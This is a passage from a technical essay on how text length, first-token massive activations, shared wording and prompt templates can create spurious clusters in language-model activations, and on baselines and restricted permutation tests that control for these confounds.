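This happens because the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and turns it towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously. In Llama 2 7B, the activations of different first tokens vary before that block, but their cosine similarity is close to 1 after it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the affected token's properties are highly consistent across inputs and layers, so it is reasonable to treat $M$ and $u$ as approximately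 constant.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate in the small model Pythia-410M was 17,536, on the first token at layer 8. That value alone would add 1,754 to the coordinate's average over 10 tokens and 438 to its average over 40 tokens. In a version of the model with gated attention, which can scale down each attention head's output, the largest coordinate was 378.

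The effect occurs only in intermediate layers, which researchers study most often. In Qwen3 8B, Sun and colleagues found that the large values appear at the 7th of 36 layers and persist until the last two, where the network cancels them. If family purity jumped at layer 7 and dropped at the end, there would be good reason to suspect that text length was producing the families.

Some models barely produce extreme activations. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest activation was 3,818 with the standard design, 520 with an extra normalisation step after each block, and 153 with a bounded function in place of normalisation. All three models predicted text about equally well. Two models can therefore differ in family purity on the same texts because of their normalisation, even if they represent the families equally well.

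### Punctuation, last tokens and truncation

Periods and newlines can produce the same large activations, because some of them attend mostly to themselves in early layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found large values on "Summer" and on the first period. In a text with one such period, the two tokens together contribute about $2M/T$. In a headline without a period, the first token contributes only $M/T$, so headlines and sentences would separate into two families even at equal length.

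A last-token read-out avoids the $M/T$ term, but the result then depends on which token comes last. If the texts in one family end in question marks and those in another end in periods, the researcher is comparing two different tokens. The read-out may also pick up a large activation directly. In a one-sentence text, the last token is often the first period. If that period has a large activation, all such texts will have nearly the same vector and will form a tight cluster regardless of their content.

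Cutting all texts at a maximum number of tokens makes the long texts equal in length but leaves the short ones unchanged. If activations are read from the last token, it also creates a new difference, because the long texts now stop mid-sentence while the short ones still end in punctuation. Cutting every text to the same length removes the length difference when activations are averaged over tokens, but it discards everything after the opening.

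### Measuring the effect of length

Liu and Shu (2026) isolated the effect of text length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words (*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*). They averaged each comment's token activations from DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, and computed the mean cosine similarity between comments. The mean similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. In BGE, a model trained to place similar sentences close together, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. In mpnet, another model of that kind, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

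Averaging alone predicts a rise like DeBERTa's. If all comments share a common component of norm $c$, and each word adds independent scatter of norm $s$, the cosine between two comments of $T$ words is about

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+s^2/T}$$

Fitting this to the 0.904 at 10 words gives 0.993 at 150, which is higher than the measured value. That makes sense because words in the same comment share a topic, so their scatter cancels more slowly than that of independent words.

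Subtracting the overall mean did not remove the dependence on length. After centring, the mean cosine between DeBERTa vectors was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupied their own region. A family of 10-word texts and a family of 150-word texts would therefore separate after centring even if both were excerpts from the same comments.

It is hard to predict whether similarity will rise or fall with text length. In Stack Exchange answers, Liu and Shu found that similarity rose with length in DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words in mpnet, and hardly changed in BGE.

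Some evidence suggests that length matters less than this. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) agrees that the embeddings of longer texts lie closer together but argues that the main cause is how much the meaning shifts from sentence to sentence. Averaging over varied sentences moves the embedding towards the middle of the space. If this explanation is right, equalising length won't be enough to prevent apparent families when the texts in one family stay on one subject and those in another change subject.

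*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) correlated each coordinate of an embedding with relative text length over 4,410 examples and concluded that none had a reliable correlation. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance alone would give about 0.015 for 4,410 independent examples. Many coordinates may therefore vary slightly with length, and these shifts can add up to a large distance. But the principal components had no strong correlation with length, so that embedding model may resemble mpnet more than DeBERTa.

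### Removing length from the activations

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, encountered an effect of word length while looking for regular geometry in the features of sparse autoencoders. They expected pairs of words with the same relation, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern, to differ by roughly parallel vectors, but their first search found mostly noise. They then examined the early activations of Gemma 2 2B and found that the first principal component of the differences mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorted the parallelogram that the four should have formed.

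"The Geometry of Concepts: Sparse Autoencoder Feature Structure" treats word length as a "distractor" when clustering the differences between the activations of paired words. It removes word length with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions along which groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. The differences then formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation between the words, which shows that a surface property can hide structure as well as create it.

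LDA uses the group labels, so it needs the same precautions as a supervised map. With a few hundred word pairs in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it could make the clusters much tighter even if the labels were random.

Regression can correct for text length without using the labels. The researcher predicts each coordinate of the activations from text length $T$ and keeps the residuals. The regression should include $1/T$ as well as $T$ or its logarithm, because the first-token term is proportional to $1/T$. If the families differ in length, the regression also removes part of any real difference between them.

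Removing one or two leading directions is less reliable, because text length usually affects more directions than that. In Liu and Shu's centred DeBERTa vectors, the first direction accounted for 56 per cent of the remaining similarity and the next four for 29 per cent. The monthly values of both correlated with comment length at more than 0.8.

Centring can also distort comparisons if the researcher then rescales the vectors to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on short stories from an earlier experiment, in which stories by writers who had seen an AI-generated idea were more alike than stories by writers who had not. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike in all three models. Their vectors lay closer to the overall mean, so centring left them short, and rescaling magnified their noise.

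### Shared words

Two texts that share many words have similar averages, and in a simple case we can work out exactly how similar. Suppose each text has $T$ distinct tokens, and the vectors of different tokens are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Let the texts have $m$ tokens in common. Their averages are

$$a=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{w\in A} e_w, \qquad b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{w\in B} e_w$$

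where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens in the two texts and $e_w$ is the vector of token $w$. In the dot product $a\cdot b$, every pair of different tokens contributes zero and every shared token contributes $1/T^2$, so the total is $m/T^2$. By the same reasoning, the squared norm of each average is $T/T^2 = 1/T$. The cosine similarity is therefore

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{m/T^2}{1/T}=\frac{m}{T}$$

which is simply the share of tokens in common. If the texts have different lengths $T_1$ and $T_2$, the same steps give $m/\sqrt{T_1T_2}$.

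Shared templates alone can produce apparent families. For example, two families of 20-token prompts might each have a 12-token template, with 4 tokens common to both templates. The other 8 tokens carry each prompt's content and are different in every prompt. Two prompts from the same family then have a cosine of 12/20, or 0.6, and two from different families have a cosine of 4/20, or 0.2. If each family has more than $k$ prompts, family purity is exactly 1.

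Related words have similar vectors, so real token vectors are not orthonormal, and two texts can be close without sharing any words. Each layer also mixes information from the surrounding text into every token's activation, which should weaken the link between an activation and the word it started from.

### How far context overrides the word

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured how long that link lasts. They took unrelated four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a noun in the fourth sentence, and recorded that noun's activation at every layer of Qwen3-8B. Each dataset had 10,000 passages and between one and 10,000 different nouns, with each noun ending the same number of passages, $m$.

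They then computed the "same-word fraction", the share of an activation's $m-1$ nearest neighbours that belong to the same noun. This is family purity with each noun treated as its own family. In the early and middle layers it was close to 1 in all the datasets, so an activation's nearest neighbours almost always came from the same noun in unrelated passages. In the final layers it fell to about 0.2 to 0.4 in the datasets with the most nouns.

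Even the lower figures show that the word strongly influences the activations. With 5,000 nouns and two passages for each, only one of the other 9,999 activations can match any given one, so random labels would give a fraction of 0.0001. Osman and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why the fraction declines in late layers.

When a study groups words into categories, repeated words can make the categories look like clusters. Suppose a study uses 20 animal nouns and 20 tool nouns, each in 30 different sentences, and measures family purity with $k=10$. If nearly all neighbours in the middle layers are the same noun, purity will be close to 1, but it would also be close to 1 if the 40 nouns were split into families alphabetically. To learn anything about animals and tools, the researcher has to exclude neighbours with the same noun. Raising $k$ also brings in other nouns, since at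 most 29 neighbours can match, but $k$ must reach 58 to guarantee that at least half the neighbours have a different noun.

The measurement applies to activations taken at the word itself. An average over a whole story, or the activation at the final period, depends much less on any single word.

The number of different words in each group can even reverse a conclusion. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. Nouns had the higher value at almost every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When both groups had 25 words with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher value, so the richer meanings of nouns probably don't explain the first result.

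Masking words can also show how much a grouping depends on them. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) recorded last-token activations for scientific abstracts in six fields. Most pairs of fields were linearly separable, meaning that a single flat boundary (a hyperplane) could put all of one field on one side and all of the other on the opposite side. The researchers then masked the rarer words, which tend to be specific to a field, and raised the frequency threshold step by step.

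Saglam and colleagues could no longer separate computer science from electrical engineering after masking just 10 per cent of the keywords, while other pairs stayed largely separable up to 50 or 60 per cent. They conclude that information about the field is spread over implicit cues, including sentence structure and typical turns of phrase. This is reasonable, but a habit such as opening with "we prove that" is still a matter of wording. For most pairs, the experiment rules out a small set of technical terms as the explanation, but it does not rule out style.

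### Format and instructions

Prompts in a family often share the same instructions and layout, which then act like shared words. Saglam and colleagues gave chat models questions from three benchmarks, with and without an added sentence of about 15 tokens asking the model to think step by step and show its reasoning. The activations for the two versions were linearly separable, more consistently than the activations for different scientific fields.

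The two sets contain the same questions, so they do not differ in subject. If only one family of prompts contained such an instruction, a researcher could easily mistake the instruction's effect for a difference in topic.

When Saglam and colleagues added the difference between two group averages to the activation of the final token, the model reliably switched to step-by-step answers. So the groups reflect the instruction, which does affect the model's answers, rather than the content of the questions.

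Linear separability is a much weaker property than visible clustering. When there are fewer points than coordinates, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of points, even if the labels are random. Saglam and colleagues excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason. The same limit applies to the instruction test, because 1,000 questions, each with and without an instruction, give only 2,000 points, while a model such as Mistral 7B has 4,096 coordinates. Accuracy on questions not used to fit the boundary would be better evidence.

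Separable sets may also have very low family purity. Suppose the instruction shifts every question's activation by the same vector. If the shift is smaller than the distances between questions, each question's nearest neighbour is its own copy from the other set, so purity with $k=1$ is zero. A hyperplane can still separate the sets perfectly if the shift lies in a direction in which the questions don't vary. If the shift is much larger than those distances, purity is 1. Which case applies depends partly on the read-out. In an average over a 60-token question and a 15-token instruction, 15 of the 75 tokens are identical across prompts. With a last-token read-out, an instruction placed at the end changes the tokens immediately before the read-out, and perhaps the last token itself.

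### Scoring the same neighbours under rival labels

The quickest way to check for such causes is to recompute purity from the stored neighbour lists using other labels, such as the text's length band, template, source, or first or last token. This requires no new activations. The labellings should have similar numbers of categories of similar size; otherwise, the comparison should use corrected purity. Marsili and colleagues used 12 equal-sized categories per labelling and found that part of speech fitted the neighbourhoods of text tokens better than the source dataset did.

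If length band scores higher than family, length organises the neighbourhoods more strongly than family does. Whether length explains the family score also depends on how closely the two labels are associated.

Suppose there are two families of equal size, and 80 per cent of family A is short and 80 per cent of family B is long. Suppose also that the network groups texts only by length, so that a text's neighbours always come from its own length band but are otherwise random. A short A text has 80 per cent A neighbours and a long A text has 20 per cent, and the same holds for B with the bands exchanged. Expected family purity is

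$$0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The chance formula gives a purity of about 0.5, so a plain shuffle test would easily reject the null hypothesis. But a measured purity of 0.68 would not be evidence of a family effect beyond length, while 0.9 would be hard to explain by length alone.

Another test is to search for each text's nearest neighbours only among texts of the other length band. Family A makes up 80 per cent of the short texts and 20 per cent of the long ones, so random neighbours would give a purity of $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, or 0.32. If the measured purity is well above that, texts of the same family lie closer together than chance predicts even when their lengths differ. The same calculation works for templates and sources.

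### Purity from length and word counts

A text-only baseline computes family purity from surface features of the texts, without using the network. To test length, the researcher represents each text by its token count alone, finds the $k$ texts closest in length, breaking ties at random, and computes family purity. A result near chance means the families hardly differ in length. In Liu and Shu's Reddit data, a classifier given only the length of a comment distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning users with an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance. A classifier using embeddings with the effect of length removed reached 0.69 in one forum in 2019, so length cannot explain that separation.

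Liu and Shu used two other methods to test how the network responds to length, which this baseline doesn't show. They were re-examining Liu's earlier study, which had found that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022 while those by liberal users changed far less. First, they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, regardless of who wrote it. The replacements reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups. Second, they cut comments from a single pool of long ones to the lengths each group had written each month. This reproduced 78 per cent of the difference, even though both groups now had the same content.

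The second method is easy to apply to families. The researcher takes texts unrelated to the study, cuts them to the lengths found in each family, runs them through the network with the same read-out, and computes purity. Any purity above chance in these texts is due to length.

The usual baseline for shared words is TF-IDF, which represents each text as a list of word counts and multiplies each count by $\log(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain word $w$. Words that occur in every text therefore get zero weight. If all words had equal weight and occurred at most once per text, the cosine between two lists would equal the $m/T$ derived above. Family purity computed from these cosines, with the same $k$, estimates how much word overlap alone would group the texts.

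*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* includes such a comparison, but with classifiers instead of purity. It covers 636 short sentences expressing states of mind from despair to compassion, each with a score from -5 to 5 and one of seven ordered levels.

| Vectors | Variance in score explained ($R^2$) | F1 for the seven levels |
|---|---|---|
| Five neural representations | 0.634 to 0.791 | 0.568 to 0.712 |
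| TF-IDF | 0.444 | 0.421 |

The study concludes that word statistics alone cannot explain the structure. But TF-IDF recovered more than half as much of the variance as the best network did, and a UMAP map of the word counts still had a faint gradient from low to high scores.

TF-IDF is also a weak baseline here. It treats "despair" and "hopeless" as unrelated, and 636 short sentences give it few repeated words to learn from. The networks' advantage may therefore come from representing word similarity rather than the speaker's state of mind. It could also come from style, since sentences at the higher levels may use more reflective phrasing, according to the study.

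Beating a baseline rules out only the explanations that the baseline can represent. TF-IDF does not capture synonyms or word order, and the usual rescaling removes most information about length. A stronger text-only baseline would average static word vectors, which capture similarity between words but no context. Hollowell found that much of the emotion geometry is already present in such vectors, so a stronger baseline can substantially change the comparison. A sensible test uses several baselines, tunes each as carefully as the network's own read-out, and compares the network with the best of them.

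### Untrained networks

An untrained baseline replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and keeps everything else. Meaningful structure can survive this change. If every token starts with a random vector of several thousand numbers, the vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Two texts' average vectors are therefore similar to the extent that the texts share tokens. Random layers distort this pattern but don't necessarily erase it.

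Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found evidence that a lot of structure survives when a model's weights are randomized. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and they scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores for trained and random models were similar, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model they overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which removes all information about which token it is.

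The models did differ on another measure. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues did not measure neighbourhoods, but their results suggest that an untrained network acts largely as another word-overlap baseline, and that comparing it with a trained network is most informative in later layers.

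The baseline tests different things depending on how the weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because weights at the start of training can have a very different scale. In one version they also kept the trained token embeddings. If a trained network beats that version, its layers have added something beyond what the embeddings contain. If the embeddings are random too, the comparison shows only that training made a difference somewhere. A single random network may be unusual, so the baseline should be an average over several.

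Even if a trained network separates the families better than an untrained one, that doesn't show that it learned the categories. The large first-token activations depend on learned weights, so one wouldn't expect them in a random network. These activations alone could make the trained network far better at separating families of short texts from families of long ones.

If a word-count baseline separates the families as well as the network does, the network may still represent more than vocabulary. Suppose the families are recipes and legal contracts. Word counts alone would probably give a purity close to 1, the maximum, so the network could not score much higher. We would expect the two to tie if the network only encoded which words appear, but also if it had a rich concept of a contract, because in these texts the concept and the vocabulary always occur together. Sofroniew and colleagues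 expected a simple embedding model to recover much of their emotion geometry, and that would not have counted against their claim that Claude represents emotions. To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher needs texts in which wording and meaning vary separately, such as contracts written in the vocabulary of a recipe.

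## Nulls that hold length and wording fixed

To rule out length or wording as the explanation, a researcher can use a restricted permutation, which shuffles labels only among texts that are similar in the confound. Each shuffled labelling is then as strongly associated with, for example, length as the real one. If purity is higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the confound alone does not explain it.

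### Shuffling among texts of the same length

Suppose that in the eight-text example the texts at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are short and those at 10, 11, 12 and 13 are long. Family A then has three short texts and one long one, and family B has one short text and three long ones. If labels can move only among texts of the same length, the single B label on the left has four possible places and so does the single A label on the right. This leaves 16 of the 70 relabellings:

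| Position of the two strays | Purity | Number of relabellings |
|---|---|---|
| Both at an end of their clump | 0.625 | 4 |
| One at an end, one inside | 0.5 | 8 |
| Both inside | 0.375 | 4 |

The average null purity rises from 0.43 to 0.50, and the p-value rises from 0.14 to 4/16, or 0.25. The plain shuffle included 36 labellings with two texts of each family in each clump. Those labellings have no association with length, and their purity averages only 1/3, so including them made the real labels look better than they should.

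Suppose that family A consisted of exactly the four short texts. Purity would be 1, and the plain shuffle would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. But the restricted shuffle would allow only one relabelling, the real one, so its p-value would be 1. No statistic could separate family from length in these data, so the researcher would have to collect some long A texts or short B texts.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this method a local permutation test. The test's null hypothesis is that labels are exchangeable among texts with the same value of the confounder, a weaker assumption than exchangeability across the whole dataset.

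The average of the restricted null has a formula too. Let band $b$ contain $n_b$ texts, $n_{bc}$ of them from family $c$. If a text and its neighbour are both in band $b$, they share a label with probability

$$\sum_c \frac{n_{bc}(n_{bc}-1)}{n_b(n_b-1)}$$

If the neighbour is in another band $b'$, the probability is $\sum_c \frac{n_{bc}}{n_b}\cdot\frac{n_{b'c}}{n_{b'}}$. In the example, every neighbour is in the same band, so the probability is $(3\times2+1\times0)/(4\times3)=0.5$. Unlike chance purity, this average depends on which points are neighbours, because it accounts for how much the activations group by length.

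It is also the better baseline for an effect size. The eight texts have a corrected purity of 0.34 against the plain chance value, but 0.25 against 0.5.

### How wide to make the bands

Real texts vary in length, so the researcher has to sort them into length bands and shuffle within each band. In a wide band, one family's texts may still be shorter than another's, and the shuffle destroys that difference along with the other differences between the families.

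Length bands of equal width in tokens are a poor choice when the read-out is a mean that includes the first token. In the earlier example, where the first token has a norm of 1,000, its contribution to the mean changes as much between 10 and 11 tokens as between 100 and 1,100. For controlling this contribution, a band ten tokens wide is far too coarse for headlines and finer than necessary for long stories.

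One can check whether the bands are narrow enough by representing each text by its token count alone, computing family purity from those counts, and testing it with the same restricted shuffle. If the result is significant, the families still differ in length within the bands, and the bands should be narrower.

Narrow bands reduce the test's power. Suppose we cut the eight texts into four bands of two (0 and 1, 2 and 3, 10 and 11, 12 and 13). The first band then contains only A texts and the last only B texts. Shuffling labels within a single-family band changes nothing, so such a band contributes no evidence, however many texts it holds. The other two bands allow four relabellings in total. The real labels have the highest purity of the four, but the p-value is still 0.25, the lowest value four relabellings allow.

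A set of $m$ matched pairs, each with an A text and a B text of the same length, allows $2^m$ relabellings. Ten pairs allow 1,024. Swapping the two family names throughout leaves purity unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A small study can therefore use strict matching if the researchers plan for it when choosing the texts, since finding pairs afterwards is much harder.

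*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sorts items into ten bands by token length, then drops items until the two sets being compared have the same length distribution. This discards data but makes the score itself fairer, whereas a restricted shuffle changes only what the score is compared with.

### Weighted shuffles

A band boundary at 100 tokens separates texts of 99 and 101 tokens but may leave texts of 101 and 149 tokens in the same band. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by allowing all shuffles but making some more likely than others.

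The researcher first estimates $q(c\mid T)$, the probability that a text of length $T$ belongs to family $c$, for example with a logistic regression of family on length. The program then draws each reassignment $\pi$ of the labels $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} q\bigl(y_{\pi(i)}\mid T_i\bigr)$$

A label common among long texts will therefore usually be assigned to a long text. Family sizes and the rest of the test stay the same.

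Listing every permutation would take too long, so Berrett and colleagues provide a sampler that builds the shuffle in random steps. One step might pick two texts and either swap their labels or leave them alone. Suppose short texts belong to A with probability 0.75 and long texts with probability 0.25, and the program picks a short A text and a long B text. The current arrangement has weight $0.75\times0.75$, or 0.5625, and the swapped one has weight $0.25\times0.25$, or 0.0625. The program therefore swaps the labels with probability $0.0625/0.625$, or 10 per cent, whereas a plain shuffle would make both arrangements equally likely.

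For the eight texts, these probabilities give an average null purity of 0.63, so by this test the observed purity of 0.625 is about what length alone would produce. The p-value is 0.45, compared with 0.25 from bands, because the weighted shuffle lets the three-to-one split in each clump vary, while bands hold it fixed. In 31 per cent of the shuffle's draws, all four A labels fall on the short texts, which gives a purity of 1.

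The weakness is that $q$ is an estimate. Eight texts are far too few to estimate it well, and a logistic regression will be wrong if, for example, one family has both very short and very long texts. Berrett and colleagues bound the extra false positives in terms of the error in this estimate. They also show that, for the worst possible statistic, the excess is no larger than in an older method by Candès and colleagues, which draws new labels from $q$ instead of rearranging the existing ones.

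Weighting becomes more attractive than banding as the number of confounds grows, because $q$ can depend on length, final punctuation and number of sentences together. Bands for each combination of these would soon contain only one text each.

### When one more restriction removes an effect

*EuclidFM* shows how much a test's result can depend on what the shuffle holds fixed. Its network turned brightness measurements of 90,258 astronomical sources, made in many ways and at many wavelengths, into vectors of 128 numbers. The sources come from three fields of the sky observed by different sets of telescopes, which is an obvious confound. Brightness is another, since it varied smoothly across the t-SNE map.

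In one test, an average of 12.4 of the 15 nearest neighbours of a point-like source (one that looks like a point rather than an extended object) were also point-like. The researchers then shuffled the labels only among sources in the same field whose brightness fell in the same quarter-magnitude interval (magnitude is the astronomers' brightness scale), and the average fell to 4.3. Brightness and field therefore explain only a small part of the grouping.

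Another apparent effect involved sources that the catalogue flags because its software had to separate them from an overlapping neighbour. The largest tenth of sources by apparent size had an average of 2.85 flagged sources among their 15 neighbours, compared with 1.20 for the rest. Shuffling the flags within field, brightness interval and size group gave a difference consistent with the observed one. Large sources tend to lie near other large sources and are more often flagged, which is enough to produce the difference. A shuffle within field and brightness alone could not have accounted for this explanation, because it would not have preserved the flag rate in each size group.

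Much the same problem can arise with text. Suppose a researcher shuffles within length bands and finds that formal letters have mostly formal neighbours. If letters from the same template lie close together and some templates are more formal than others, shuffling only within both length band and template could remove the whole effect. A restricted test controls only for the properties the researcher holds fixed.

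*EuclidFM* also tested for organisation by signal quality, using a statistic that doesn't require categories. For each source, the researchers drew pairs of other sources from the same field and checked whether the one nearer to it in the 128 dimensions was also nearer in signal-to-noise ratio. This was true of 74.9 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent expected by chance. When they drew pairs only from sources of similar brightness, agreement fell to 52.3 per cent. Brightness and signal-to-noise are strongly correlated in these data (0.940), so nearly all of the apparent organisation by signal quality was due to brightness.

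### Taking length out of the activations

Instead of restricting the shuffle, one can regress length out of the activations, but this works only if the regression has the right shape.

With the same invented first-token norm of 1,000, texts of 10, 20 and 40 tokens lie at 100, 50 and 25 along the first token's direction. Fitting a straight line in $T$ to equal numbers of texts of each length gives fitted values of 89.3, 66.1 and 19.6, and residuals of 10.7, -16.1 and 5.4. The residuals have zero linear correlation with length, but the 20-token texts lie more than 20 units from both other groups, while the scatter within each length is only about 3 to 6 units, as before. A family made up mostly of 20-token texts would still look like a cluster, and a check for linear correlation with length would not detect the problem.

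Including $1/T$ in the regression removes this term, but the exact form of the whole effect is unknown, so a flexible curve is safer. *EuclidFM* used a cubic spline, a smooth curve assembled from pieces, to predict the log of each measurement's reported uncertainty from brightness. It then added the 128 coordinates to the model and fitted both versions on two fields of the sky. On the third field, after sources with the largest uncertainties were excluded, adding the coordinates reduced the typical error by 24 to 37 per cent. The vectors therefore carried information about uncertainty beyond what brightness provided, although neighbours in the 128 dimensions hardly resembled each other in uncertainty.

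A researcher could make the same comparison for families by predicting family from a spline in length, adding the activations, and checking whether predictions for new texts improve. But this tests whether the activations contain information about family beyond what length provides, which is a weaker claim than high purity.

Regression on the mean also does not correct the spread, so even if it corrects the mean perfectly, short texts may still have mostly long texts as neighbours. It therefore seems best to use regression with a restricted shuffle, rather than instead of one.

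### Corrections that vary more than the null

Any adjustment estimated from data adds its own uncertainty, which Braun found can overwhelm the test. He tested whether activations show that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, using a classifier to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that were probably not in the training data. The two sets may also differ in style, so the obvious correction is to subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses only surface features such as length and letter sequences.

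In simulations without contamination, this subtraction produced false alarms in 3 per cent of runs with 96 surface features and 98.8 per cent of runs with 1,200. A larger set of features is harder to fit, so the surface classifier did worse and the activations looked better by comparison. Beating a badly fitted text-only baseline is therefore not evidence.

Braun replaced the subtraction with a placebo baseline. He split the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface and measured how well the activations at each layer separated them. The method worked in simulations, and he then applied it to real language models, including in six audits of Pythia models. He detected no contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions.

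Tests on the real models also revealed a fault that had not appeared in the simulations. When he re-estimated the baseline from different random splits in four audits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. If the two sources of variation are independent, the correct null is 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the one he had used. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once he included the extra variation.

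The same problem can arise with family purity. A researcher might cut unrelated texts to the lengths found in each family, compute their purity, and subtract it from the purity of the real texts. A different random choice of unrelated texts would give a different correction, so the researcher should repeat the choice many times and include the resulting variation in the null.

### Overlap belongs to pairs of texts

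Each text has its own length, so texts of similar length can be grouped into bands. Lexical overlap is measured between pairs of texts, and it often cannot be turned into groups. For example, "the bank approved the loan" shares "loan" with "the loan paid for the boat", which shares "boat" with "the boat left the harbour", but the first and third sentences share only "the". Any way of grouping the three either separates two sentences that overlap or puts together two that don't.

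One can still group texts with roughly similar wording by clustering their word counts, then shuffle labels within each cluster. This works well for templates, which create distinct groups of very similar texts, but poorly for gradual differences in vocabulary. Finer clusters help, but if vocabulary nearly determines family, each cluster will contain a single family and shuffling will change nothing.

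Another option is to exclude neighbours whose overlap with a text exceeds some limit, and to fill the list with the next nearest texts. As with near-duplicates, the chance value then has to allow for the exclusions, which a plain shuffle of the labels doesn't do. Suppose 384 texts fall into six equal families, and the limit excludes 30 members of each text's own family and no other texts. If the activations carried no information about family beyond wording, the remaining neighbours would match with probability $33/353$, or 0.09. A plain shuffle would still average $63/383$, or 0.16, because it ignores that the excluded texts all came from the text's own family. A purity of 0.14 would then look below chance, although it is about 1.5 times the correct chance value.

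The paired comparisons in *EuclidFM* suggest a method that needs no limit. It compares each text with two others that overlap with it equally in wording, one from its own family and one from another, and records which has the closer activation. If wording alone explains which activations are close, the text from the same family should be closer about half the time. Because the comparisons share texts, a confidence interval for the result should come from resampling whole texts or templates.

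### Regressing distance on overlap

A more ambitious approach uses every pair. Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between the activations of texts $i$ and $j$, $O_{ij}$ their lexical overlap, and $F_{ij}$ a variable that is 1 if they belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The researcher fits

$$D_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 O_{ij} + \beta_2 F_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

A negative $\beta_2$ means that texts in the same family are closer than their shared words predict.

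The 200 texts give 19,900 pairs, but each text appears in 199 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the usual formula for the standard error does not apply. The program shuffles the family labels over the texts and rebuilds the table of $F_{ij}$, which is equivalent to permuting its rows and columns together. This preserves the dependence between pairs that share a text. Tests of this kind go back to the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel devised in 1967 to detect clusters of disease.

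However, like every plain shuffle, this one removes the tendency of texts in the same family to share more words. Including $O_{ij}$ in the regression corrects for this only if overlap affects distance in the way the equation assumes.

Even when distance depends only on overlap, the fitted $\beta_2$ often won't be zero. For texts made of equally many perpendicular token vectors, the cosine between two texts' averages equals their overlap $O$. Once every average is scaled to length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2O}$, which is not linear in $O$. Suppose there are equally many same-family and different-family pairs. Half the different-family pairs have an overlap of 0 and half 0.6, while half the same-family pairs have 0.6 and half 0.8. The fitted $\beta_2$ is then -0.027, and with thousands of pairs, an effect of that size can easily be statistically significant. Using squared distances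 makes $\beta_2$ exactly zero in this example, but squared distances between real activations are unlikely to be exactly linear in overlap.

Modelling overlap as a flexible curve is a partial remedy. Another is to regress $F$ on $O$ first and permute the rows and columns of the residuals, which is more robust but still approximate. If texts come from templates, the shuffle has to move all texts from the same template together. The regression also gives distant pairs as much weight as close ones, so it may miss families that show up only among near neighbours.

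*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* includes a Mantel-type test of whether the same words are similar in two networks. The test shuffles the words in one network among others of equal length. In every comparison, the networks agreed more than in any of the 1,000 shuffles, even when one network had random weights. Holding only length fixed may achieve little, because two networks can still agree if both respond to the shapes of letters. The paper therefore draws only limited conclusions from this agreement.

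### Rendered words in image networks

The same study has the most careful recent treatment of wording in a purity test. It tests whether DINOv3, a family of networks trained on images without captions or labels, places written words with similar meanings near each other. The researchers printed each word on the same 96 photographs. For each resulting image, they made a control with a scrambled texture in place of the letters, and subtracted the control's activation from the word image's. They averaged these differences over the photographs and subtracted the mean over the whole vocabulary, leaving one vector per word.

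The purity test covered 384 nouns (animals, devices, food, people, plants and structures) and 192 brand names in six industries. To keep spelling from predicting category, the researchers sorted the words into four clusters by the two- to four-letter sequences they contain. They required every cluster to have 16 words from each noun category and eight from each industry. They also divided the words into three bands by length and shuffled category labels only within each band.

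A second test checked whether the categories extend to new words. It averaged the vectors of half the words in each category and assigned each remaining word to the category with the nearest average.

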